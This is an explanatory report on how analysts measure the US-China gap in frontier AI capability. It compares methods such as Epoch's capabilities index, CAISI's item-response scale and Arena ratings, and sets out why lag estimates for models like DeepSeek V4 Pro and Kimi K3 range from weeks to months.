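# Measuring the frontier AI gap between countries and what imitation economics predicts

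## What does it mean for one country to be months behind another in AI?

A frontier model is one of the most capable artificial intelligence models at a given date. Only a few companies build them, because training one takes huge numbers of specialized chips and scarce expertise. The main ones in the United States are Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (the GPT models behind ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini). The leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM) and Alibaba (Qwen). All of them release new models every few months, and researchers compare the models on benchmarks, which are fixed, scored sets of questions or tasks.

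Because the best scores have risen fairly steadily over time, people can express a difference in ability as a difference in months. If a Chinese model from December does as well as an American model from September, one can say that China trails by three months. Capability lag is the general term for the time between one developer or country reaching a level of capability and another reaching it.

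Most of the argument concerns the United States and China because other countries are further back. The research group Epoch AI rates models on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It combines scores from many benchmarks using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together. In its data to December 2025, every model at the top of the scale since 2023 was American, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. France's Mistral, a leading European developer, trailed both. Its Mistral Medium 3, from May 2025, scored 135, while OpenAI's o3 and Alibaba's Qwen3, both from the month before, scored 147 and 139. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) thinks Europe has the money and talent to compete but has shown little interest in doing so.

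### Chinese models and open-weight models

A closed model runs only on servers that its developer or a business partner controls, and customers use it through an app or a programming interface. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numerical parameters learned in training, so anyone can download, run and modify them. A company can cut off a customer of a closed model, but not someone who has already copied an open model's weights.

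The lag of Chinese models behind American ones differs from the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones, because some American models are open-weight and some Chinese models are closed. Meta published the weights of its Llama models, OpenAI those of gpt-oss-120b and Amazon those of Ergo, while Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is closed. The two lags are easy to confuse. As Epoch AI points out, they look much alike because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed.

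In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine learning researcher Raschka (2026) measured the lag of open-weight models on 3 December 2026, using an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a score that a closed model had reached 93 days before that date. For the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, the lag was 177 days. The 93-day open-weight lag is also China's lag only if no Chinese company had a better closed model at the time.

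The open-weight lag and China's lag can change independently. If an American company published the best open weights in the world, the open-weight lag would shrink but China's would stay the same. Something close to this happened in 2024, when Meta's Llama 3.1 405B came out only 71 days behind the closed frontier by Raschka's count, a figure that has no bearing on China's lag. Semafor's *US could sanction top Chinese AI models* (2026) reported that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some of the country's top systems. If Chinese companies started keeping their best weights private, the open-weight lag would grow while China's stayed the same.

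A single model can give two different figures for the gap, depending on whether the gap is measured to the model's release or to the publication of its weights. According to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, up to eleven days later.

Which lag matters depends on the concern. For rivalry between states, it is the lag between countries, closed models included, while for criminal misuse it is the lag of open-weight models, whatever the developer's nationality. AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, was comparing open-weight with closed models when it found the open-weight ones four to seven months behind in hacking skill, although the open-weight model in question was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards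 and Innovation, which tests models for the American government, also distinguished China's domestic frontier from the worldwide open-weight frontier in its report on an earlier Kimi model.

### Looking back and looking forward

"Seven months behind" can mean two things. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader was at the level the follower has now. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. Past releases are enough to estimate the backward-looking lag. The forward-looking lag is a forecast and, as scaling01 says, it depends on assumptions about computing power, talent and how much AI speeds up its own development.

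The gap can mean how long ago the leader had the follower's current capabilities, or how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current ones. The two are equal only if the follower retraces the leader's path at the leader's pace. A follower that copies well might be eight months behind and need only four to reach the leader's current level, while one that is short of chips might be four months behind and need eight. Published figures typically look backward, so "China is seven months behind" doesn't necessarily mean that in seven months China will have what America has today.

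Projected gaps can also mislead, because their length depends on the start date. In July 2026, scaling01 drew a trend line through Chinese scores and projected that it would reach the level of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview around 7 March 2027. The article reports an 11-month gap, counting from Anthropic's launch of Mythos Preview in April. Counting from mid-July, when scaling01 was writing, the wait was under eight months.

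### Models arrive in steps

Developers release models every few weeks or months, so the public record of progress rises in steps, and a follower's score usually falls between two of the leader's. To estimate the gap, an analyst can match the follower to the leader's model scoring just above it, match it to the one scoring just below it, or fit a smooth line to each side's scores and measure the distance between the lines.

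An invented example shows how far apart the answers can be. Suppose two countries release these models in one year:

| Leader's release | Score | Follower's release | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 100 | 1 February | 86 |
| 1 May | 110 | 1 June | 98 |
| 1 September | 120 | 1 October | 104 |

How far behind is the follower on 1 October, with its score of 104?

- **Match above.** The leader's first model at or above 104 is the one from 1 May, so the lag is five months. This flatters the follower, since the May model scored 110 and the follower is not there yet.
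- **Match below.** The leader's best model at or below 104 is the one from 1 January, so the lag is nine months. This is too harsh, because the follower has already passed that model.
- **Trend lines.** The leader's scores lie on a line that rises 2.5 points a month. The best-fitting straight line through the follower's three scores rises 2.25 points a month and stands at 105 on 1 October. The leader's line passed 105 on 1 March, so the lag is seven months.

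The gap between the lines is also widening slowly. The forward-looking lag, counted from 1 October, is between six and seven months, because the follower's line reaches the leader's current score of 120 in the second half of the following April. By then the leader's line is at about 139.

Raschka looks for the first day on which a closed model equaled or beat the open-weight model's score. For each day, Epoch AI finds the last time the leading American model was no better than that day's best Chinese model. That is the day before the first better American release, so the two methods are nearly equivalent, except that Epoch counts scores within one point of each other as equal. The estimated lag depends heavily on how strictly an analyst defines a tie. For the first five months of 2026, Epoch AI put the open-weight lag at four months, treating an open-weight model as level with a closed one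 if it came out ahead in at least 5% of statistical re-estimates of their scores. Requiring the open-weight model's central estimate to be strictly higher would have given six months from the same data.

scaling01 prefers trend lines, because they treat both sides alike and show whether the gap is growing. The price is that the answer depends on the type of curve, and that a smooth line hides a real break in the trend. Nor does the trend figure have to fall between the two matches, as it does in the example. For Kimi K3, which was a jump over earlier Chinese models, scaling01's lines gave a longer lag than either match did.

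The lag also depends on the day it is measured. In the example above, the lag by matching is five months on 1 October, but it will be seven by 1 December if the follower releases nothing more. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, though the model had not changed. A release-day figure shows the follower at its closest, whereas Epoch's daily averages also include the days between releases.

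### What release dates and scores leave out

All these methods use the date on which the public, or at least some customers, first got a model. Developers finish models earlier than that, and how much earlier varies. The effect is simple arithmetic:

lag between releases = lag between completions + follower's delay − leader's delay

If an American company waits three months to release a finished model and a Chinese company waits one, the gap between their release dates understates the real lag by two months.

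The delay between a model's first use or announcement and its release is sometimes large. Anthropic's employees could use a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the launch on 7 April, though scaling01 cautions that it may not have been the same version. Epoch's data list o3 as published on 20 December 2024 and released on 16 April 2025. No Chinese model had passed o3 by December 2025, so China was then about eight months behind counting from the release. Counting from the announcement, it was about twelve months behind, if the model OpenAI announced was as good as the one it shipped.

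Epoch AI warns that the leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models, and Raschka makes a similar point. In July 2026, scaling01 suspected that American companies were holding back their best models because the legal position on releasing them was unclear. That would make the measured lag shorter than the real one. Correcting for it would also require knowing how long Chinese developers delay their releases, which outsiders rarely know.

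A capability lag also doesn't measure price, use or scale. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* reported that Kimi K3 finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, on the text leaderboard of the evaluation company Arena, and cost 40% less. The technology specialist Alvin Graylin told DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) that for 98% of customers a difference of one or two percent is not worth paying 10 to 20 times more. Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, argues that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to cheaper, open Chinese models.

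The gap in adoption can differ from the gap in benchmark scores. Huxiu's *中美大模型2026年差距判断* (2026), an essay on a Chinese business site, cites a report from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in which Chinese open models made up about 41% of a year's downloads worldwide. Among consumers, ChatGPT was still far ahead. The essay estimates that Chinese models have more or less caught up in everyday Chinese conversation, but will need another one to two years to catch up on long, complex programming jobs and two to four years to win steady use by companies around the world. Both periods are much longer than the lags in benchmark scores.

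Countries can also differ in how many copies of a model they can run. Two countries could have equally good models on the same day, even if one has a million of the newest chips to run them on and the other has fewer or older ones. As scaling01 notes, this difference matters for anything that depends on how much work AI systems do, and benchmark scores don't measure it.

### Why governments want the number

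Officials treat the lag as a measure of how much leeway they have. Chow (2026) recalls in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, that some experts put the American lead at three years or more in late 2022. The lead later shrank to months. In April 2026 CAISI (2026) judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro to be about eight months behind, and according to Axios, policymakers took comfort in estimates of six to twelve months.

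Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and its scores on some tests were close to those of American models only weeks old. Within a week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions on Chinese developers were possible. The administration complained that Moonshot had copied Anthropic's Fable model through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that officials had earlier considered putting Chinese AI companies on the Entity List, a trade blacklist that would cut off American access to their models without a license. On 23 July, CAISI and AISI published a joint test in which K3 scored well below other frontier models in hacking skill. By then, Chow wrote, Washington was debating how tightly to control access to its own frontier models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models at home and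 how to get the rest of the world to adopt American AI.

The number also figures in the argument over safety rules. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) described chief executives arguing that they cannot slow down for fear that China will catch up. Whether China would catch up is a question about the future, which a lag measured from past models cannot settle, whether it is eight months or a few weeks. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) say we should ask what the gap would look like if American companies slowed down. They separate what China achieves with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States through routes such as distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. If American models stopped improving, progress that comes from copying them would presumably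 slow, while homegrown progress would continue.

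## How are benchmark scores turned into months?

To turn scores into months, analysts first place every model on one scale of ability, even though the models took different tests, and then find when the leader reached the follower's current level. They need a common scale because no single benchmark stays useful for long. On three mathematics contests that CAISI used in April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96% or 97%. Those tests are too easy to measure the gap between the two models, but most models from 2023 would have scored near zero on a test hard enough to separate them.

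### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Item response theory comes from education, where it lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. It uses the simplest version, which has one parameter for each task:

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the probability that a model solves a task, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. The function σ turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it, and a model one unit above has a 73% chance.

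Nobody can observe a model's ability θ or a task's difficulty δ directly, so CAISI starts with a table of which models solved which tasks and searches for the values that fit it best. In April the table covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks. Models that took several tests make it possible to compare those tests. If the same models do well on one test and badly on another, the second test must be harder, and the estimated ability of a model that took only the second is adjusted upward to account for that.

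The odds that a model succeeds at a task, p/(1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. When two models attempt the same task, δ cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their abilities. CAISI scales ability so that a 400-point difference multiplies the odds by ten, as in chess Elo ratings.

On that scale CAISI put GPT-5.5 at 1260 and V4 Pro at 800. The difference is 460 points, and 10^(460/400) is about 14, so GPT-5.5 has 14 times V4 Pro's odds of solving any given task. What that means in practice depends on the task:

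| Task | V4 Pro's chance | GPT-5.5's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 5% | 43% |
| Medium | 50% | 93% |
| Easy | 95% | 99.6% |

On a benchmark with equal numbers of these three kinds of task, V4 Pro would score 50% and GPT-5.5 would score 79%. The odds of success implied by those scores differ less than fourfold, so the scores greatly understate the 14-fold difference in odds on each task. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, the models actually scored 46% and 79%, respectively.

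### Weights, missing scores and error bars

CAISI gives each domain the same weight, and each benchmark the same weight within its domain, so that benchmarks with many tasks don't outweigh those with few. SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software repairs, has 489 tasks in CAISI's version, while one of the mathematics contests has 30. The choice of domains therefore matters. In April there were five, including abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro was 33 percentage points behind GPT-5.5. By July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) no longer included abstract reasoning.

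Missing scores are less of a problem than they would be in a plain average. For example, CAISI ran V4 Pro on only part of its hacking benchmark and used the fitted difficulties of the tasks to estimate a score of 32% on the whole benchmark.

The error bars mostly reflect how many informative tasks a model attempted. If a model solves half of 40 tasks that all have the same, known difficulty, the 95% confidence interval for its ability is about ±108 points. With 400 such tasks, it is about ±34. A task that a model has a 95% chance of solving provides about a fifth as much information as one it has a 50% chance of solving. GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro each had an interval of ±28 points. The interval for Kimi K3's hacking score was much wider because UK AISI and CAISI estimated it from a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

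These intervals don't account for the choice of benchmarks or for test conditions, such as how much text a model may produce while working on a task.

### A slope for each benchmark

CAISI chose the one-parameter formula because it is simple and predicts well. But in that formula every task separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply, while real tests vary in how sharply they do so. On FrontierScience, a set of science problems, GPT-5.5 beat V4 Pro by only 79% to 74%. That is hard to reconcile with a 14-fold difference in the odds of solving each problem, unless nearly every problem was either easy or too hard for both models.

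Epoch AI allows for this in the Epoch Capabilities Index by adding a slope for each benchmark:

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. The formula predicts a model's score on a whole benchmark, where CAISI's predicts success on a single task. Epoch's own example compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
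|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A steep benchmark like ARC-AGI ranks models well if their capability is close to its difficulty, but it barely separates the rest, which all score near zero or near 100%. A shallow benchmark covers a wider range less precisely. Epoch AI estimates model capabilities and benchmark difficulties and slopes together from scores on 41 benchmarks, and this fit determines each benchmark's influence, so nobody sets the weights by hand. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Google DeepMind funded and some of its researchers helped write, describes the method.

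A model doesn't need a score on every benchmark, but Epoch includes it only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. The fit gives a range of plausible values for each model, and Epoch publishes the average and a 90% interval. It then fixes the scale by convention, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. The scale has no true zero and no maximum, so a score of 150 doesn't mean a model is 15% more capable than one at 130.

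Epoch AI's published scores also change as it adds results and refits all of them. GPT-5.5 Pro led Kimi K2.6 by 7.8 points in the data for Epoch AI's analysis of early 2026 and by 10.7 points in the data from 1 September, although both models had been out since April.

### From points to months

To convert a score gap into months, an analyst needs to know how fast the leader's scores were rising. CAISI fits a straight line to the scores of each country's frontier models, starting with the release of OpenAI's o1, when frontier models began to reason at length before answering. A model counts as frontier if it scored higher than every earlier model from the same country.

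CAISI judged V4 Pro to be about level with GPT-5, which was eight months older. If the American frontier rose 460 points from that level to GPT-5.5 in those eight months, it gained nearly 60 points a month, a tenfold increase in odds every seven months. At that pace, the ±28 points on V4 Pro's score correspond to about two weeks either way.

Epoch AI's index moves more slowly relative to its error bars. Since September 2024 the frontier has gained 14 points a year, up from 6 for earlier models, which did not reason at length. Kimi K3 came out on 16 July 2026 and scored 157.3. Epoch's line for the frontier passed that level around 10 February, so K3 was five months behind. Dividing the gap in points by the yearly gain gives the same answer, since the line had reached 163.4 by July and 6.1 points at 14 points a year is about five months. But the 90% interval for K3's score ran from 154.7 to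 159.7, so even if the line is exactly right, K3 could have been three to seven months behind.

The lag in months depends as much on the leader's speed as on the size of the gap in points. A 6-point gap equaled a year at the leader's old pace and equals five months at its new one. A follower can therefore fall further behind in points while its lag in months shrinks.

### Why points and months disagree

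Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged by four months in early 2026, with an average gap of 8 points. But at 14 points a year, 8 points is about seven months. Most of the difference comes from Epoch's lenient definition of a tie, since a strict one gives a lag of six months. Revisions to the scale also blur the comparison, but the remaining difference of about a month might be expected anyway if the frontier moves in jumps.

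Dividing a score gap by the average yearly gain assumes steady progress, so it can give a very different lag from measuring how long ago an earlier model reached the same score. In Epoch AI's September data, GPT-5.5 Pro raised the frontier from 158.6 to 161.7 on 23 April 2026. This put the best open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, another 3.2 points behind, which is nearly three months of average progress. Under the second method, its lag grew by only one day, because it was still level with the same earlier American model.

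A follower's release can have the opposite effect. On 27 January, Kimi K2.5 beat the previous best open-weight model, DeepSeek-V3.2, by 1.8 points, or about six weeks of progress at the average pace. But V3.2 had scored just below OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and K2.5 scored just above it. The frontier barely moved between o3 and GPT-5, which came out in August, so on a strict match K2.5 cut the lag by almost four months in a day. Jumps like these help explain why Epoch AI found that China's lag had varied between four and 14 months since 2023.

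### Weighted averages and votes

The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, which Raschka used to measure the open-weight lag, is much simpler. It is a weighted average of nine tests of economically useful work, on a scale from 0 to 100. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives June 2026 scores of 56 for Claude Opus 4.8, 55 for GPT-5.5, 51 for GLM-5.2 and 44 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

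People choose the weights, and their choice can change the ranking. Suppose one model scores 70 in coding and 40 in mathematics, and another scores 60 in both. With 70% of the weight on coding, the first model wins 61 to 60. With equal weights, it loses 55 to 60. scaling01 calculates that agent work and short coding problems make up 58% of the index, and objects that the index ignores how hard each test is. scaling01 also concedes that the index ranks models much as users would, and suggests reading it as a measure of everyday usefulness.

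The tests Artificial Analysis runs don't share a unit. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported Kimi K3's result as 53% on an automation test and as a rating of 1668 on GDPval-AA, a test of professional work. Anyone combining these results has to decide how many rating points count as one percentage point.

A scale that stops at 100 also compresses differences near the top, so equal gains in score don't represent equal progress. scaling01 found that stretching the index with the inverse of σ made it fit the ECI better, cutting the average error by 37%.

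Arena works from votes. People compare answers from two models and pick the one they prefer, and Arena turns the results into ratings. The arithmetic is close to CAISI's, with a rival model in place of the task:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(rating of A − rating of B)/400))

A widely quoted figure for the gap between the United States and China, 2.7%, comes from the ratings of two models. It appeared in the 2026 AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University, and Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) took its headline from there. ciw.news' *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S.* gives the ratings for March 2026 as 1,503 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview. The American model's lead of 39 points is 2.7% of 1,464, and a lead of that size means it should win about 56 of every 100 votes that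 aren't ties.

The percentage means very little because the zero on the rating scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, no votes would change, but the gap would fall to 1.6%. If it subtracted 1,000, the gap would be 8.4%. By the same formula, a chess player rated 2800 should be the favorite by more than 3,000 to one over a player rated 1400, even though the first rating is only twice the second.

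A percentage gap also contains no dates, so getting a lag from Arena requires estimating when the best American model was rated 1,464. Caixin Global reports that in February 2025 DeepSeek-R1 was rated 1,400, which was 0.4% behind OpenAI's o1. The top American rating was therefore about 1,406 then, and it was 1,503 thirteen months later, a gain of seven or eight points a month. At that rate, the 39-point gap equals about five months of progress. The conversion is rough, since Arena's ratings from different dates may not be strictly comparable, but it shows that a gap of 2.7% can be consistent with a lag of several months.

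### Can one number describe ability?

Each of these scales combines many abilities into one, which can hide large differences between them. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 came first on Arena's ranking for building web interfaces, with 1,679 points to Claude Fable 5's 1,631. But on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, K3 solved about 39%, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models came close to 90%. The lag can also depend on the domain even when the method stays the same. CAISI fits a separate scale for hacking, on which GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was similar to a model from February. On CAISI's overall scale, it was similar to one from December.

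The main argument for summarizing capability in a single number is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI compared the rankings that 17 benchmarks produce and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings. The median was 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, not much lower than the 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that the weighted sum of scores that best explains the variation between models accounts for about half of it. The next pattern, which explained much less, was being good at working as an agent but relatively weak at vision and mathematics. Anthropic's models showed it most.

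Other researchers have found different numbers of underlying abilities in language models. The *ADELE technical blog* cites two studies from 2023, one that found three and another that found only one.

High correlations are also easier to get when the models were released years apart, as Epoch AI notes, since a model from 2026 beats one from 2023 at almost anything. Comparisons between countries involve models released only months apart, where the common factor is weaker and differences in what each company worked on matter more.

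The correlation between scores could come from a single underlying ability that raises all of them, or from developers paying to improve many separate skills at once. Epoch's analysis gives slightly more support to the second explanation, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at mathematics. If the second explanation is right, a Chinese company could catch up in the areas it paid to improve and stay well behind in the others, and its average lag would not be accurate for either group.

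*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Gregory Lewis, 2026) argues that even if a single ability existed, the distances on the scale would come from the assumed formula. The logistic curve σ fixes how much ability it takes to go from 27% to 50%, or from 50% to 88%, and other curves fit the benchmark data about as well. Benchmark designers also build their tests to separate the models available at the time, which makes it hard to tell progress in the models from changes in the tests. Lewis concludes that scores can show which of two models is better, but not by how much.

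The objection weakens some lag estimates more than others. Matching a Chinese model to the first American model that beat it uses only the order of the scores, so stretching or squeezing the scale would barely change the date. A trend line also depends on the distances between scores, as does any claim that a country gains so many points a year or will catch up by a certain month.

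## Why do published estimates of China's lag range from under two months to eight or more?

Analysts, companies and government agencies have published more than a dozen estimates since October 2025, ranging from five weeks to ten months. DeepSeek wrote in its technical paper that V4 trailed the frontier by about three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026). *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis (2026), timed how long open-weight models took to pass particular American ones. A mid-2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks measured the open-weight lag separately on public and private tests.

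| Date | Source | Method | Models compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2025 | Epoch AI | ECI, average | Best open-weight and best closed | 3 |
| Dec 2025 | Epoch AI | ECI, average since 2023 | Best Chinese and best American | 7 (range 4 to 14) |
| Apr 2026 | DeepSeek, via Council on Foreign Relations | Developer's own judgment | V4 and the frontier | 3 to 6 |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek's published scores | V4 Pro and Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | 2 |
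| May 2026 | CAISI | CAISI's own tests, IRT | V4 Pro and GPT-5 | 8 |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | ECI, average since January | Best open-weight and best closed | 4 |
| Mid-2026 | Comparison of 17 benchmarks | Dates of reaching set scores | Best open-weight and best closed | 4 to 6 on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |
| Jul 2026 | CAISI | CAISI's own tests, IRT | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| Jul 2026 | scaling01 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Kimi K3 and Opus 4.8, Fable 5 | 1.2 to 1.6 (trend lines: 2.9) |
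| Jul 2026 | scaling01 | ECI, preliminary score | Kimi K3 and GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 to 5.3 (trend lines: 6.1) |
| Aug 2026 | Cloutier and colleagues | Average of four agent benchmarks | Kimi K2.6 and Opus 4.5; GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | 4.8; 6 |
| Dec 2026 | Raschka | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Fable 5.1 | 3 (2 when the weights came out) |

Some of these figures differ because they measure different things. Epoch AI's seven months is an average over three years for all Chinese models, while Raschka's three months is for the best open-weight model on one day. But differences in dates or nationality can't explain why estimates for V4 Pro alone include two, three to six, and eight months, or why those for Kimi K3 range from 1.2 to 6.1 months.

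### DeepSeek V4 Pro: two months or eight?

CAISI produced both the lowest and the highest estimate of V4 Pro's lag. It judged V4 about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old, based on DeepSeek's published results. In CAISI's own tests, V4 performed level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek's paper compares V4's reasoning and agent skills with those of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5, which were four to five months old, so DeepSeek had not claimed to be two months behind.

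CAISI chose its list of tests before it saw any results, so it could not pick the ones that made V4 look bad. It ran V4 on its own cloud servers with the settings DeepSeek recommends and checked the installation by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Two of the nine benchmarks were held out: the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, which a few outside companies may have seen, and CAISI's own PortBench, in which a model rewrites a command-line program in a different programming language.

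| Benchmark | Task | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (held-out) | Rewriting programs | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (held-out) | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software repairs | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| FrontierScience | Science problems | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 90% | 91% | 96% |
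| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics contest | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics contest | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics contest | 96% | 94% | 99% |

On the first three benchmarks, V4 averaged 41%, compared with 56% for Opus 4.6 and 76% for GPT-5.5. On the other six, V4 averaged 88%, compared with 87% for Opus 4.6 and 92% for GPT-5.5. If CAISI had run only those six, V4 would have looked level with Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, and the lag would have been about two months, the same as on DeepSeek's tests. So nearly all of the difference between the two-month and eight-month estimates comes from the first three benchmarks.

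*Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026), an issue of a newsletter about open models, objects to CAISI's use of all three benchmarks. It points out that CAISI ran V4 on only part of the hacking benchmark and extrapolated the rest, that CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard, and that PortBench is private.

The first two objections don't seem strong enough to overturn the result. Without the hacking benchmark, V4 still trails Opus 4.6 by 16 or 17 points on the other two. CAISI scored every model on ARC-AGI-2 the same way, so its method would explain V4's deficit only if it hurt V4 more than the others.

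PortBench is private, which is a harder problem to solve. If its tasks suited American models, or its grading had a fault, nobody outside CAISI could find out. CAISI said in May that it would publish a detailed description later, and its July report on GLM-5.2 contains two sentences on how the test works. Releasing the tasks would solve the problem but would also let developers train on them, which CAISI wanted to avoid.

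On the other hand, the six benchmarks that favor V4 can hardly show a gap. Every model in the table scored at least 90% on four of them. On FrontierScience, GPT-5.4 mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, scored 74%, above the flagship Opus 4.6, so that test isn't much help in separating flagships. That leaves SWE-Bench Verified, where V4 was five points behind Opus 4.6. The three disputed benchmarks therefore deserve more weight than these six, but three benchmarks are a weak basis for a figure that policymakers quote.

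Brand and Lambert also think that CAISI's simple, standardized test program fails to get the best performance out of any model. Brand believes better testing would show open models closer to the closed ones than the benchmarks suggest, while Lambert believes it would show them further behind.

### Public tests and private tests

Developers can raise a model's score on a public benchmark without improving the model at much else. If the test's questions and answers get into the training data, which is called contamination, the model can recall answers instead of working them out. Developers can also train on practice tasks that closely resemble the test, without using its questions. Cloutier and colleagues say this is easy with public benchmarks. Kimi K3 may score higher than Claude Fable 5 on their own agent tests, yet they still prefer Fable for their daily work. A held-out test prevents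 contamination, but developers can still practice on the same type of task.

The comparison of 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private, shows how much this could matter. For each test, it records when a closed model and an open-weight model first reached each of a series of scores, usually five percentage points apart. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview came out on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 reached several of the same scores on 20 January 2025, so each of those scores counts as a lag of 4.3 months. About 110 such measurements gave a recent lag of four to six months on the public tests and eight to ten on the private ones. On both kinds of test, the lag was shortest around R1's release and has grown since. The results since July 2024 are almost the same if only Chinese open-weight models count.

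That is independent support for CAISI's figure, since other organizations ran these private tests. But several things could make the private lag look longer than it is:

- Some of the private tests are not fully private. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, and the ARC tests have passed through the servers of closed-model companies. Any benefit from that went to the closed models.
- People who run private tests often use outside hosting companies for Chinese models, to keep the questions away from the developers. If a host runs a model badly, its score drops.
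- The private tests also cover different skills. All three benchmarks in the reasoning category are private, so a weakness in reasoning would look the same as an advantage from knowing the test.

The analysts also had to decide which scores to exclude because an important model had never been run on the test. Claude Opus 4.7 made the first round of these decisions, and the analysts overruled some of them.

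Training toward public tests shortens the measured lag only if the followers do more of it than the leaders. That is plausible, because the large American companies can use feedback from their many business customers and so may depend less on benchmark scores, but it is a guess. If it is right, the lag on real work could be longer than the lag on private tests as well as public ones.

GLM-5.2 is a second case where a developer's claim and an outside test disagreed. When Z.ai released the model on 16 June 2026, it placed the model's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which was then less than three weeks old. CAISI found its overall capability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. On PortBench it scored 42%, against 61% for Opus 4.8, and CAISI judged it significantly weaker than even Opus 4.6. CAISI did agree that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model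 for coding when it came out.

Cloutier and colleagues also placed GLM-5.2 six months behind GPT-5.2, using four agent benchmarks that CAISI did not use. Because two groups matched the same pair of models using different tests, this is one of the better supported figures in the table.

Some of the drop in CAISI's estimate of China's lag, from eight months for V4 in April to six for GLM-5.2 in June, may come from a change in the tests, so it doesn't establish that China gained two months on the United States. On the eight benchmarks used for both models, GLM-5.2 beat V4 by more than three points only once, on the hacking puzzles, and it did slightly worse on PortBench. Yet CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with an American model four months newer than the one it had matched with V4. Between the two evaluations, CAISI had dropped ARC-AGI-2, one of V4's worst tests, and added a new hacking benchmark.

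### Which abilities count

Lambert (2026) argues in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that treating the gap as a single distance hides which capabilities account for it. In July, for example, Kimi K3's lag ranged from a week to over seven months depending on the test.

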